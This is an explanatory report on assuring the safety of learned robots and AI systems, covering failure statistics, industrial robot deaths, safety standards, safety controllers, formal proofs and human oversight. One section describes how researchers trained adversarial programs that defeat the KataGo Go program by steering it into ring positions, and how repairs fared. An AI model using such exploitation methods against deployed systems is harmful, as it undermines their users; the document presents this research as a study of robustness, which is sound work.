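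Siemens reports that the HMND 01 Alpha, a robot from the British company Humanoid, met all its targets in a logistics trial, including 60 container moves an hour. That rate amounts to 480 moves in eight hours. If these were attempts and exactly 90% succeeded, 48 failed, or one every ten minutes on average.

### What repetition does to a success rate

A 99% success rate would be excellent in a laboratory demonstration. On a line that runs 1,000 cycles a day, it means ten failures a day:

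expected failures = number of cycles × (1 − success rate)

At 1,000 cycles a day, the robot needs a success rate of 99.9% to average one failure a day. For a 95% chance of a day without failures, it needs about 99.995%, because all 1,000 cycles have to succeed and 0.99995^1000 is about 0.95. Small differences between high success rates can therefore mean large differences in how often failures occur. Xiaomi's robot succeeds 98% of the time and the workers 99%, so the robot fails twice as often.

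How much a robot's failures matter depends on who has to fix them. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts a day and each failure takes a worker five minutes to fix. At a 99% success rate, the 10 failures take 50 minutes, which may be acceptable. At 90%, the 100 failures take more than eight hours, so the robot needs a full-time helper. A robot that picks up a dropped part and tries again may need no help, even if its first attempts succeed less often.

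For this reason, *Habilis-β* (2026) proposes running a robot continuously, typically for an hour, and counting interventions. An intervention is any time the robot exceeds the time limit for a cycle or an operator has to stop it. This also captures problems that build up, such as parts gradually filling the workspace, which trials with a fresh start each time would miss.

### Dropped parts and injuries

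A success rate gives very little information about injuries. A dropped part and a blow to a worker's head each count as one failed cycle. A dangerous movement can count as a success if the arm swings past someone's face and then puts the part in the right place.

The safety stops in Arkhangelskiy's test come a little closer to measuring danger. The operator stopped 4.2% of runs with each of the two best models and 18.6% with the weakest, SmolVLA. These stops don't necessarily mean anyone was at risk, because an operator may also press the button to protect the equipment. But the operator was watching the robot, which a factory worker nearby often isn't. Li and colleagues add that a physical action can't be taken back, and that a slow safety check may come too late. Factories therefore use separate safety controllers that can slow or stop the robot whatever the learned policy commands.

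Robots injured and killed people long before robots could learn. In 1979 a machine that fetched parts at a Ford plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, struck and killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into the storage racks. In 2015 a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, Germany, crushed a contractor who was helping to set it up inside its safety cage. Safety researcher Larry Layne counted 41 robot-related workplace deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, often during maintenance.

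Machine learning played no known part in the Ford and Volkswagen deaths, and very few industrial robots used learned policies in the years Layne studied. The machines mostly moved as programmed, while someone stood where the programmers had assumed nobody would be. The role of learning is less clear in a 2023 case in South Korea. A robot that stacked boxes of peppers crushed a technician who was checking its sensors, reportedly because it failed to distinguish him from a box. This was a perception error, but press reports did not establish whether the recognition software had been trained or programmed by hand.

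In November 2025 Robert Gruendel sued Figure AI, which makes some of the newer robots, for dismissing him as head of product safety after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also said that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure AI denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

We can't estimate from the older deaths how often learned robots will hurt people. A learned policy can react to a person in view, which might prevent some accidents, but its movements are harder to predict, which might cause others. Comparing the two kinds of robot would require records of injuries and of the hours people spent within reach of each. The deployment figures from BMW, Xiaomi and Siemens include neither.

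## Does a high test score mean a reliable system?

The 98% success rate that Xiaomi reported for its robot is an average, so it doesn't show whether the robot fails at random or always on the same kind of nut. These two kinds of failure would need different remedies.

Average performance is the share of cases a system gets right. Consistency is the share of cases it gets right on every one of several attempts. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the cases it handles worst, including any that an opponent has picked for that reason.

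Suppose two programs that read X-rays both average 90% accuracy. Program A has a 10% chance of error each time it reads a scan. Program B always reads 90 scans in 100 correctly and always misreads the other 10. If each program reads every scan four times, A gets only 66% of the scans right all four times (0.9^4), while B gets 90%. However, A is still right 90% of the time on the scans that B always misreads. Taking the majority of three readings would raise A's accuracy to 97.2% but leave B's at 90%, because B's readings of a scan always agree, even when they are wrong.

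Success in a game depends mostly on average performance. Deep Blue lost a game to Kasparov and still won the match, because a loss gives the opponent only one point and the next game starts from a fresh board. In a hospital, average performance affects how many patients benefit, but an inconsistent system may give different advice to two patients with the same symptoms, and slightly better doses for a thousand patients do not make up for a fatal dose given to one. Similarly, the days on which Knight Capital's software had worked did not offset its 45 minutes of faulty trading.

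### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program and, like AlphaZero, learned mainly through self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. Each attacker started from random play and learned only from its own moves in games against fixed copies of KataGo, first early, weak versions and later the newest one. When searching for a move, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

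The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a second attacker, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

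The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Searching further reduced KataGo's losses, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a fast home computer.

The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, but people can copy its trick. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional a win against anyone. Other people have since used the trick against several other leading Go programs.

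A match in July 2026 gives a sense of how strong KataGo is apart from this weakness. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top professional, became the first to beat it in an official game, but with a two-stone head start. Shin had lost the first game and went on to win the third (천, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*). He apparently won by ordinary good play and needed the two extra stones to do it, whereas someone who knew the weakness could give KataGo nine stones and still win.

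In other games too, a strong average can hide a weakness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic were closely matched against each other but differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to beat them. The study ran this test only once per program, so the exact gap is uncertain.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

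KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its self-play training in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang's team then trained the attacker further against the updated KataGo, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, attacker and defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. In the other, the team replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained new attackers against each defence:

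| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defender | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (KataGo, December 2023) | 512 | 91%, with a different trick |
| Ring positions in training (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42%, with the attacker from the last round |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

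The defences helped. After nine rounds, the defender beat every earlier attacker most of the time, and the attacker that won 81% of games against it won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research group, reports that one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version of KataGo fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as many positions. But the 81% attacker needed less than 5% of the defender's computing power, and most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. People find these versions about equally easy to defend against, but the program had to learn each one separately.

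Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, since the weakness remained after a change of network. Self-play can end up covering only a narrow set of positions, as Tesauro warned in 1995.

A newer design looks better, but its test was easier. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and cut the attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. They tested it on 24 of the original attacker's games and did not train a new attacker against their program. KataGo's repaired versions had also done well against the original attacker.

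How much such a weakness matters in other fields depends on whether anyone is looking for it. Ordinary opponents had played KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited its weakness. Fraudsters do search for such flaws, but a hospital's patients do not usually try to defeat its software, so a similar flaw there would do harm only as often as a case that triggers it came up by chance.

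### Easy questions, asked again and again

Language models can be inconsistent even when nobody is trying to make them fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, and those within a group differ slightly in wording, names or layout. Every model answered every question six times.

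For a single question, the measure of consistency is the chance that four answers picked from the six are all correct:

chance of four correct = (ways to pick 4 of the c correct answers) / (ways to pick 4 of all 6)

A model that answers a question correctly in five of six tries has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is only 5/15, or 33%. Kelly and colleagues score a group of four questions by multiplying the four results, so a model has to be right on all 16 tries.

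| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try but averaged 86% on the strictest measure. If they had failed at random on about 3% of attempts, they would have scored about 61% (0.97^16). They did better because their errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. The models therefore resemble both of the invented X-ray programs, and asking again would fix only some of their errors.

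Extra reasoning improved results on text much more than on pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strictest score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Misread images caused 73% of all wrong answers. These results are a reason for caution about using a general model to read scans or guide a robot, although the exam did not test systems built for those jobs.

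The scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the exam is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about four percentage points. But the gap between one try and many is not unique to this exam. Kelly and colleagues cite research on AI agents in which consistency from run to run improved more slowly than accuracy.

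### What a record without failures can show

Suppose a system has worked on n cases without a single failure. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, meaning that the result of one does not make failure in another more or less likely, the chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

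(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean cases it gives a limit of 3%, very close to the exact 2.95%.

A buyer who wants to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the buyer can only show that the failure rate is below about one in 333. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the test has to run to about 4,700 cases. A good system can also miss the target by bad luck. One that fails on average once in 10,000 cases has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000.

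The same reasoning applies to rates per hour. For safety functions such as an emergency stop, engineers set limits of around one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show that a robot fails less often than that, testers would need three million hours without a dangerous failure. This would take one robot running day and night 342 years, or a hundred robots almost three and a half years. Figure AI's robots worked 1,250 hours at BMW. Even if none of them had a dangerous failure in that time, this would only rule out rates above about one in 417 hours.

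The formula also assumes that someone notices every failure. If a clinic learns of only half of its missed diagnoses, a record with no known misses supports a limit of 6/n instead of 3/n.

### Why real cases are rarely independent

Real cases usually come in groups. Scans from one hospital share a machine and a type of patient, and the parts a robot handles in one shift come from the same delivery under the same lighting. Statisticians often make a rough correction:

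effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and r measures how similar results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 3,000 scans from 30 hospitals, 100 from each, and r = 0.1, the effective number is about 275. The limit rises from one failure in 1,000 to about one in 92. If r is 1, each hospital counts as a single case. Similarly, running a program 3,000 times on one scan may show whether it is consistent, but shows almost nothing about how it performs on other scans.

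Different AI models can also fail on the same questions. In one of Kelly's groups of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, although they came from three companies. A hospital that uses one model to check another's answers may therefore catch fewer errors than it would expect from their separate error rates.

Distribution shift is a more basic problem, because the rule of three applies only when future cases resemble the tested ones. Suppose 3,000 cases without a failure have put the limit on the failure rate at 0.1%, and the hospital then buys a new scanner that produces 2% of its images. If the system fails on 10% of those images, they add 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate, which is twice the limit. More tests with the old scanner would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong number. A software update causes the same problem, since the old results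 are, strictly speaking, for a different system.

Such an estimate can be far off, as it would have been for KataGo. A long record against ordinary opponents would have suggested that it almost never lost to weak players, but the attackers beat it by steering it into positions that had hardly ever come up in those games.

### But people make mistakes too

Defenders of AI systems can reply that doctors, loan officers and factory workers have never passed tests like these, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from a machine. Human judgement is often inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence from examinations, including British clinical examinations for doctors, where differences in strictness between examiners changed about one pass or fail result in 25. In another study, 28 people who graded computing work with the same marking guide hardly agreed with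 each other, and often disagreed with their own earlier marks. Grading work is different from treating patients, but these findings make it hard to assume that experts would give the same answer twice.

People also make mistakes on easy questions. They answered the original question in each of Kelly's groups correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models did on a single try. They had no calculators or other tools, and each person answered only once, so we don't know how they would have scored on the consistency test.

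The fair comparison for a new system is with current practice. A hospital that rejects a program for missing 1% of cancers, when its radiologists miss 2%, leaves its patients worse off. The comparison can also make testing easier. If people fail once in 100 cases, 300 independent cases without a failure are enough to show that a program does better. But the comparison sets a very strict standard where current practice is already safe. Layne counted 41 robot-related deaths in American workplaces over 26 years, so a short trial without an injury can't show that learned robots are safer.

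A person and a model with equal error rates can still make different errors. In Kelly's study, people did best on questions about pictures and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks, and the models did the reverse. A person and a model could therefore work well together, but the model may also fail where nobody expects an error. A flaw in a widely used program can affect the same kind of patient in every hospital that uses it, whereas one doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. A developer can repair the program everywhere at once, which is impossible with thousands of doctors, though the repairs to KataGo covered much less than its developer had hoped.

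A fair comparison should give people and programs the same cases, including unusual ones, and count serious errors separately. It should also measure the resulting harm, since physicians in Kenya found treatment errors in about half of visits but only 2% of patients had a treatment failure. Tseng and colleagues used a similar standard for Go, asking whether a program makes game-losing blunders that a person would not. KataGo beats every professional in an even game, but by that standard it does worse than an amateur who has learned to watch for rings of stones.

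## What evidence can show that a system is safe enough?

A test shows how a system performed on the cases it was given. Before a factory switches on a robot or a hospital starts using a diagnostic program, someone has to argue from those results that the system will be safe enough in cases that have not happened yet. Engineers call this combination of evidence and argument assurance, and they record it in a safety case.

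### A safety case for one robot cell

A safety case connects a claim about one stated use to the arguments, assumptions and evidence that support it. "The robot is safe" is too vague a claim for any evidence to settle. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the claim should specify the version of the system, its tasks, its surroundings and the risk its owner will accept.

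Suppose that a robot arm with a learned policy sorts metal parts inside a fence. The fence has one opening with a light curtain, a row of parallel beams that detects anyone who walks through. A short safety case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The arm stops before anyone who enters can reach it, and this function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours | The rows below |
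| Conditions of use | This arm and gripper, parts up to 2 kg, maintenance only with the power locked off | Work instructions, training records |
| Step 1 | People can enter only through the curtain | Inspection of the fence |
| Step 2 | When someone breaks a beam, the safety controller cuts the arm's power | Failure rate calculated from the makers' data |
| Step 3 | The arm stops in time | 100 measured stops at full speed and load, the slowest taking 0.5 seconds |
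| Step 4 | The arm cannot throw a part out of the cell | Impact tests on the fence at the arm's top speed |
| Step 5 | The arm does not restart while someone is inside | A reset button outside the cell, with a full view of it |
| Reasons to reopen the case | A new gripper, heavier parts, slower stops, or any entry that did not stop the arm | Monthly checks |

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give the standard formula for step 3:

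distance from curtain to hazard = K × T + C

K is a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, T is the time the machine needs to stop, and C allows for how far a hand can pass through the beams before the curtain detects it. With T = 0.5 seconds and C = 0.13 metres, the curtain has to stand at least 0.93 metres from anything the arm can reach.

None of the steps depends on the learned policy. The argument would hold even if the policy behaved as badly as the arm's motors allow, so the factory can retrain the policy without reopening the safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes claims of this kind, which rest on limits built into a system's design.

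*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains that under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, an argument is valid if factual and objective evidence supports every claim. By this definition, the weakest part of the example is the condition about maintenance. Training records show that workers know the rule, but not that they follow it when the line is behind schedule, and many of the deaths Layne counted happened during maintenance. The measured stops are better evidence, but only while the brakes work as well as they did on the day of the test, so the case includes monthly checks.

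### Performance levels and failure rates

The claim of less than one dangerous failure in a million hours comes from functional safety, the engineering discipline that sets limits on how often a safety function may fail and checks that they are met. A safety function is a protective action, such as stopping the robot arm when someone interrupts a light beam. A failure is dangerous if it would prevent the function from working when needed. ISO 13849, the main international standard for such functions in machinery, has five performance levels. IFA, the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, lists the failure rates for each level in its guide to the standard. The last column of the table below applies the rule of three to these rates.

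| Performance level | Less than one dangerous failure in | Failure-free test needed to show this with one machine running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10,000 hours | 3.4 years |
| b | 100,000 hours | 34 years |
| c | 333,000 hours | 114 years |
| d | 1 million hours | 342 years |
| e | 10 million hours | 3,420 years |

Designers choose the level by asking how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. In IFA's example, a machine that cuts stacks of paper needs level e because the operator's hands are under the blade in every cycle, the blade could sever them, and it falls too fast to avoid. If workers entered the robot cell only occasionally, it would need level d by the same criteria.

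Engineers calculate a safety function's failure rate from tests of its parts instead of testing the whole function for 342 years. For example, the maker of a contactor, the heavy switch that cuts a motor's power, can switch a batch of them once a second and reach a million cycles in 12 days. Suppose 10% of the batch have failed dangerously by then. In a machine that switches its contactor ten times an hour, a million cycles take 100,000 hours, so the rate is about 0.1 / 100,000, or one dangerous failure in a million hours.

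Two contactors in a row do much better, because either one can cut the power. If the controller tests both every day, the function fails only when both stick within the same 24 hours:

rate of independent double failures = (10⁻⁶ × 24)² / 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

But one cause can also disable both, such as a power surge that welds their contacts shut. If 5% of failures have a shared cause, they add 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 2,000 times as much as the independent failures. The pair still reaches level e, but adding a third identical contactor would hardly help. For designs that do not fit the standard's simplified method, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026) provides more exact calculations based on Markov models, which track a system moving between working, partly failed and failed states.

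### Why the same method does not work for a learned policy

A policy fails in particular situations rather than by wearing out as a contactor does, so it will probably make the same error when a situation recurs. Running two copies would not help, because both would fail together. IFA classes software faults as systematic, meaning that they are present from the design stage. ISO 13849 deals with them separately from the failure-rate calculation, through requirements on how engineers specify, write and test the software. Those methods assume that an engineer can say what each part of the program is for, which nobody can do for the millions of weights in a neural network.

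The remaining option is to test the whole policy, and the table shows how long this would take. More robots would shorten the test, but developers also keep changing the policy. A company that retrained its policy every month would need about 4,100 robots working day and night to collect three million hours on each version. A simulator could supply the hours, but its results would be only as accurate as its model of friction, lighting and people's behaviour.

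ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, avoids the problem by setting levels for the robot's safety functions instead of its ordinary movements. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compare the 2011 and 2025 editions. The older one required level d for all robots. The new one divides them into two classes:

| | Class I | Class II |
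|---|---|---|
| Moving mass of the arm | Up to 10 kg | Any robot that exceeds a Class I limit |
| Maximum force | Up to 50 newtons | |
| Maximum speed | Up to 0.25 metres per second | |
| Required performance level | b | d |

Safety functions on a Class I robot are therefore allowed to fail up to ten times as often, because the robot can do less damage. Any arm that lifts car parts will be in Class II. The new edition also adds functions that limit a robot's stopping time and distance, and requires makers to assess cyber threats. It replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", since even a light, slow arm is dangerous if it holds a knife.

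### A simple controller that can overrule the policy

Engineers usually leave the policy uncertified and put a much simpler safety controller between it and the motors. The controller checks a few measurements, such as the distance to the nearest person, and can slow or stop the robot without information about why the policy chose a movement.

*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that uses cameras to measure how far away a person is. Fixed rules then stop the robot, slow it down or let it run at full speed. Two computers run in parallel so that one can take over if the other fails. A language model helped turn the text of the standard into a formula, but it isn't used while the robot is running. The prototype is meant to reach level d. Duplicate computers protect against hardware faults, but if both use the same program to recognise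 people, both can miss the same person. A light curtain avoids this problem because it reacts to anything that blocks a beam.

When people and robots share a space without a fence, the controller can adjust the robot's speed to the distance between them. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. If the person and the robot are moving towards each other, the distance they need is

S = v_h × (T + v / a) + v × T + v² / (2a) + C

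where v_h is the person's speed, v the robot's speed, T the system's reaction time, a the robot's braking rate and C a safety margin. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.25 metres. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second:

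- Braking takes 1 / 2.5 = 0.4 seconds, so the robot stops after 0.55 seconds.
- The person walks 1.6 × 0.55 = 0.88 metres in that time.
- The robot moves 0.15 metres before it reacts and 0.20 metres while braking.
- With the margin, S = 0.88 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.48 metres.

If the person is 1 metre away, the same formula limits the robot to 0.56 metres per second, and at 0.49 metres the robot has to stand still. The result depends heavily on the brakes. If wear reduced braking to 1.5 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 1 metre per second would need 1.79 metres even without the margin, so it could hit a person who had been 1.48 metres away.

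This rule assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot, so it often stops a robot that is in nobody's way. A control barrier function allows finer adjustments. It is a number, h, that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. Parma and colleagues define h as the smallest distance the robot and the person would reach if the robot braked now, minus the margin. The controller accepts only commands that satisfy

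rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ sets how boldly the robot may approach the limit. With γ = 2 per second and h = 0.5 metres, h may fall by up to 1 metre per second. At h = 0.1 metres, it may fall by only 0.2 metres per second, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that always obeys the condition has h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−γt), which never drops below zero if h starts above it. The controller searches for the permitted command closest to the planned movement. If there is none, for example because someone has suddenly stepped forward, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

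In a simulation of just over four hours, an arm with the conventional rule completed 41 rounds of its task, and one with a barrier function completed 994. The second arm often strayed from its path to get around the person, which could make it hit other equipment. A version that limited these detours reduced the average deviation by 63%. Parma and colleagues tested the method on planned paths instead of a learned policy, but the condition does not depend on where a command comes from. Checking the condition requires knowing where the person is, so if the camera misses someone, h can be positive just before the arm hits them.

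A separate controller also covers only the hazards its designers thought of. One that monitors distance will not prevent the policy from putting a faulty part into a car's brakes. Workers may be tempted to disable a controller that stops the robot too often, and IFA tells designers to expect this.

### What formal proof can add

The safety controller's own software can contain mistakes, as Knight Capital's order router did. Testing finds some of them, but even a program that reads eight bytes has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take 585 years. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof to cover every input.

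Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs cover 239 entry points, places where a test program feeds data into a library. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026)). Language models make mistakes, but these cannot easily produce a false proof, because a small, separately verified program checks every step and rejects invalid ones (Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025)).

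A proof holds only for the property and the computer it describes. Claude's proofs assume a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. They do not show that a library gives the right answer, since a program that never crashes could still return zero every time. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. Their company sells verification services, but Wayne (2026), who teaches formal methods, makes a similar point in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, which says that somebody has to state a property before it can be verified.

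For a safety controller this is feasible. An engineer could state that the program never permits more than 0.56 metres per second when the measured distance is 1 metre, and a proof could cover every distance and speed. A broker could do the same for a limit on its total position. But nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a person, or the patients who have sepsis, so a proof has nothing to check the model's judgement against. Researchers can sometimes prove a narrower property, such as that small changes to an image will not alter a network's answer, but the network could still be wrong about the original image. Li and colleagues list guarantees of this kind for a robot's whole sequence of movements among the open problems.

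### When stopping is dangerous

The separate controller works because a stopped arm is usually harmless. A two-legged robot falls over if someone cuts its power, and it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. It has to keep balancing, and often finish its step before stopping, because stopping too abruptly can also make it fall.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens studied the problem using a Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot, in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. They put a light curtain across the open side, connected it to the robot by radio, and programmed the robot to stop moving but stay standing. In a comparable conventional system, the sensors, the controller and two contactors have a combined calculated rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, well within level e. The humanoid relies on the radio link and its balancing software instead of contactors that cut the power,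 and nobody has established a failure rate for the software.

As a hypothetical example, if the robot lost its balance in one out of every 10,000 stops and had to stop once an hour, it would have one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, which is too many even for level a. The certified sensors and controller would contribute less than 0.01% of that rate, so improving them would make no practical difference.

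The researchers cut the radio connection 12 times, and each time the robot stopped within 1.3 seconds without losing its balance. Twelve successes rule out only a fall rate above about 22%. The researchers put the worst-case stopping time in normal operation at about 1.1 seconds, and the curtain formula then gives a distance of 1.6 × 1.1 + 0.13 = 1.89 metres. That is more than the shorter side of the workspace, and the distance would have to be even greater if the robot were walking towards the person. A factory can reduce the danger by limiting the robot's walking speed or keeping people further away, but either change removes some of the benefit of buying a robot that can work where people do.

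Medicine and banking have no equivalent of a harmless standstill. A hospital can switch off a diagnostic program, but the patient still needs a diagnosis, and a doctor may already have acted on a wrong one. A bank that stops lending cannot take back its bad loans, and it turns away people who would have repaid. Fixed limits still help in some cases. A maximum dose can block a tenfold overdose, but not a normal dose of the wrong drug. Most of the evidence that these systems are safe enough must therefore be about the quality of their decisions.

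### What hospitals and banks use instead

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: silent running | Missing data, poor accuracy on local patients, too many alerts | How clinicians respond, and whether patients benefit |
| Medicine: pilot | Alerts that staff do not see or have no time for | Rare harms, and changes that would have happened anyway |
| Medicine: randomised trial | Whether the tool changes what happens to patients | Rare or late harms, and the effects of later versions |
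| Medicine: monitoring | Falling accuracy, and some harms too rare for a trial | Harm that nobody reports or connects with the tool |
| Banking: independent validation | Mistakes in the data, code or assumptions | Mistaken assumptions that the validators share |
| Banking: comparison with outcomes | Predictions that are too high or too low | Applicants the bank rejected, and loans that have not failed yet |
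| Banking: monitoring | A change in who applies or how customers pay | A change in how likely the same people are to repay |

In silent running, a program processes the data of current patients but nobody sees its results. This can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. For example, the AI Clinician's training data showed some laboratory results at a point when no doctor could have had them yet. On a live ward those results would be missing, and the developers would discover the fault without risk to a patient. A pilot then puts the tool in front of a few clinicians. At Penda Health, the first month of use showed that clinicians left more than a third of red alerts unresolved, which no test of the model alone could have shown.

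Only a randomised trial gives good evidence that a tool improves health, because it compares similar patients treated with and without the tool over the same period. But trials are slow, so a hospital that installs Transpara 2.1 has to judge how far the MASAI result for version 1.7 applies. Running both versions on the same stored scans is an inexpensive way to check whether the new one misses cancers the old one found, but it cannot show whether radiologists will use the new one differently.

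Monitoring can be misleading when a tool works well. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would end up in intensive care without extra treatment. Doctors respond to the alert and prevent 20 of those cases. The records show that only 20 of the 100 alerts were correct, so the alert seems to have become half as accurate. If the hospital retrained the program on these records, the program would underestimate the risk to such patients. A hospital can avoid this by hiding the alerts for a small random group of patients, but it has to justify withholding a warning that probably helps.

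Banks put more weight on checking the model itself. In independent validation, employees or outside experts who did not build a model examine its data, repeat its calculations and look for cases where it fails. They might find that a credit model was trained only on applicants whom loan officers had approved. The check is weaker if the validators learned the same methods as the developers or answer to the same manager.

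The bank later compares the predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 2% of 1,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 20 defaults. If the loans were independent, 30 or more defaults would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, so 30 defaults would be a reason to investigate. But loans are not independent, because an event such as a factory closure can cause many defaults in one town. The model may still have been reasonable given what anyone knew when the bank made the loans.

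Because defaults arrive late, banks also watch for changes in the applicants. A common measure is the population stability index:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose people with short credit histories rise from 20% to 40% of applicants, and everyone else falls from 80% to 60%. The index is 0.2 × ln 2 + (−0.2) × ln 0.75, or about 0.20. Many banks start to look more closely once it reaches 0.1 and treat 0.25 as a major change. In a recession, the index could stay near zero while defaults doubled, because the same kinds of people would apply but more of them would lose their jobs.

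Language models from outside suppliers are harder to validate in this way. A bank's validators can test the answers, but they usually cannot examine the training data, and the supplier may update the model between tests. Asking the model the same questions every week would at least show the bank when the answers had changed.

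## Can human overseers catch the errors?

Testing and monitoring leave some errors undiscovered, so banks, hospitals and factories usually ask people to oversee their AI systems as well. An overseer can approve each decision before it takes effect, watch the system and step in when something looks wrong, or set limits in advance and check the results later. "Keeping a human in the loop" usually means approving each decision. Each arrangement makes different demands on the overseer:

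| | Approving each decision | Watching and intervening | Setting limits and auditing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to judge every case | Enough between the first sign of trouble and the harm | Days or weeks, if the limits keep losses small until then |
| Information | The facts of the case, besides the system's advice | Live readings, shown next to the limits | Complete records of decisions and outcomes |
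| Competence | Ability to make the decision unaided | Ability to recognise abnormal behaviour | Knowledge of the whole process and some statistics |
| Power | To refuse or change a decision | To stop the system at once without asking anyone | To tighten the limits or withdraw the system |

Knight Capital's senior staff lacked both the information and the power they needed to intervene.

### Automation bias

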